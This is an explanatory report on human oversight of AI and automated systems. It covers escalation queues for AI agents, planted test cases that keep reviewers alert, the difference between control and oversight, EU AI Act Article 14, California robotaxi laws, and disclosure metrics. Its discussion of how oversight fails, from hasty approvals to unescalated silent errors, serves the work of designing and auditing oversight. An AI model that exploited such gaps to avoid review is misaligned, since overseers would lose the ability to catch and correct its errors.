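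The best order for answering questions depends on the whole queue, so no priority score computed from one task at a time can always get it right. Suppose task A is urgent, but a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing fact. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance of finding its fact. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task, C, needs a fact that isn't in the records at all, the person should answer B first while a search runs for A. That search will probably succeed, which leaves the person free to help C.

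Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other because both need the same person, then adds up these delays. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the delay with this method was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than when always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than when each agent finished its other work, searched once and then asked.

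Taking the shared delays into account saved more as the number of tasks grew, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. In a small test with real language-model agents, it saved 11.2% when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, but the results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks.

The model assumes that agents never act on a guess and that every answer is correct, so it measures wasted time rather than damage. An operator could move dangerous cases up the queue by giving them a high delay cost, but only if the system recognizes them as dangerous.

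### Keeping reviewers alert

The evidence for asking people fewer but more important questions is mixed. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject individual commands, but in Yan's study of a simulated errand assistant, people who got fewer prompts were no better at blocking actions that went beyond the task.

The evidence for planting test cases is stronger. Some airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags, then tell screeners whether they caught the fakes. Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that planting targets this way helps people find more of the real ones.

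Planted cases also measure c, the share of escalated errors that reviewers correct. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 82% and 95%. If they catch 9 of 10, it could be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. If 2% of a reviewer's 200 daily requests were planted errors, they would see 100 in 25 working days and spend about 2% of their time on the test. The operator has to make sure that approving a planted request has no real effect. A high score is weak evidence about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

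Regular practice without the system should help people keep their skills, though the colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice is enough. If a system halves errors, working without it one day in 20 raises total errors by 5%. Simulated cases let staff practice without causing those extra errors. A drill can also show how long staff need to get the work under control when the system fails.

### Control and oversight

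Manheim and Homewood distinguish between control and oversight. Control means operational measures, taken before or during an event, that prevent failures. Oversight means either review and correction afterward, or the policies and incentives that govern a system. For example, an approval prompt is control, while a weekly audit of approved commands and a law that makes the operator pay for damage are both oversight.

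Oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to control. For example, a person who notices an alarm can't prevent the failure without a way to stop the system.

A rule that only requires a human in the loop doesn't specify which of these the human provides. An operator could satisfy it by having someone approve decisions too quickly to read them, which looks like control but prevents very little harm. If the rule is vague enough, having someone read the logs a month later might satisfy it too.

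Manheim and Homewood want operators to document which risks each method addresses, when it acts, what people do, what conditions it needs and how it could fail. Where nothing better is available, they suggest a simple measure:

coverage × detection × remediation

If supervision covers 90% of decisions, detects 80% of the errors among them and fixes 70% of those, it fixes about half of all errors. Some researchers don't think any existing method is enough for some systems. They doubt, for example, that people can meaningfully supervise AI-written changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand the effects.

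### What the law requires

The current text of the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, not just be present. High-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, two qualified people must confirm it separately. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

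Article 14 also requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. But knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and the article sets no standard for how many errors reviewers must catch or how quickly they must respond.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

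California's newest laws mostly penalize companies after something has gone wrong. Assembly Bill 1777 lets police issue traffic citations to the makers of driverless cars (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). It also requires emergency geofencing, which uses a virtual boundary to keep cars out of an area. Senate Bill 1246 requires stronger operator support from 2028 and allows local fines of up to $10,000, but only when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*).

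The state can also restrict where the cars drive. According to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026), the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents, calling the cars an "imminent hazard." Unlike a rule about remote workers, a ban protects people on freeways even from errors the cars don't recognize.

Senator Markey asked NHTSA earlier in 2026 to investigate remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he was also working on a bill to regulate it. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended emergency planning for automated transport, but the government has since disbanded the committee, according to Smith.

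Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight that most of the policies require. Yet an agency can cite the human reviewer to justify using a flawed system it should have rejected, and blame the reviewer when the system fails. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using it at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

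One reply to Green's objection is that poor oversight is a reason to design it better. Manheim and Homewood agree that a human in the loop can be an empty formality, but they think one can provide effective control if designers build the system for that purpose and make a convincing case that it works. Removing the reviewer could also leave nobody able to reverse a wrong decision. The objection is strongest against rules that treat a person's presence as proof of safety. Article 14 avoids this problem in principle by requiring effective oversight, but its effect in practice will depend on whether regulators ask for measured results.

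### What operators would have to publish

Robotaxi companies don't disclose how often their remote workers step in. Outsiders would need four kinds of data to judge how well escalation works, so that figure alone wouldn't be enough.

| What to publish | Useful form | Figure that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Requests per 1,000 miles or tasks, and how often the answer changed the system's plan | Number of requests alone |
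| Waiting times at peak load | The slowest 1% of answers in the busiest hours, and requests that nobody answered | Average wait over a year |
| Reviewer accuracy | Share of planted errors caught, and how many were planted | Approval rate |
| Silent failures found later | Errors in a random sample of decisions that the system didn't escalate | Number of complaints or crashes |

Silent failures are the hardest to measure because someone has to recheck decisions that looked fine. Manheim and Homewood warn that companies have an incentive not to look very hard for their own failures, so an outside auditor may need to choose and check the sample.

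Suppose an auditor rechecks 10,000 of the 10 million decisions that a system didn't escalate and finds three errors. That suggests about 3,000 silent failures, though the true number could plausibly be from 600 to 8,800. If the system escalated another 6,000 errors, then r, the share of errors it escalates, is about 67%. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and do equally well on real ones, escalation prevents about 53% of all errors, with a plausible range of 32% to 73%. Rechecking 100,000 decisions and finding 30 errors would narrow that range to 47% to 60%.
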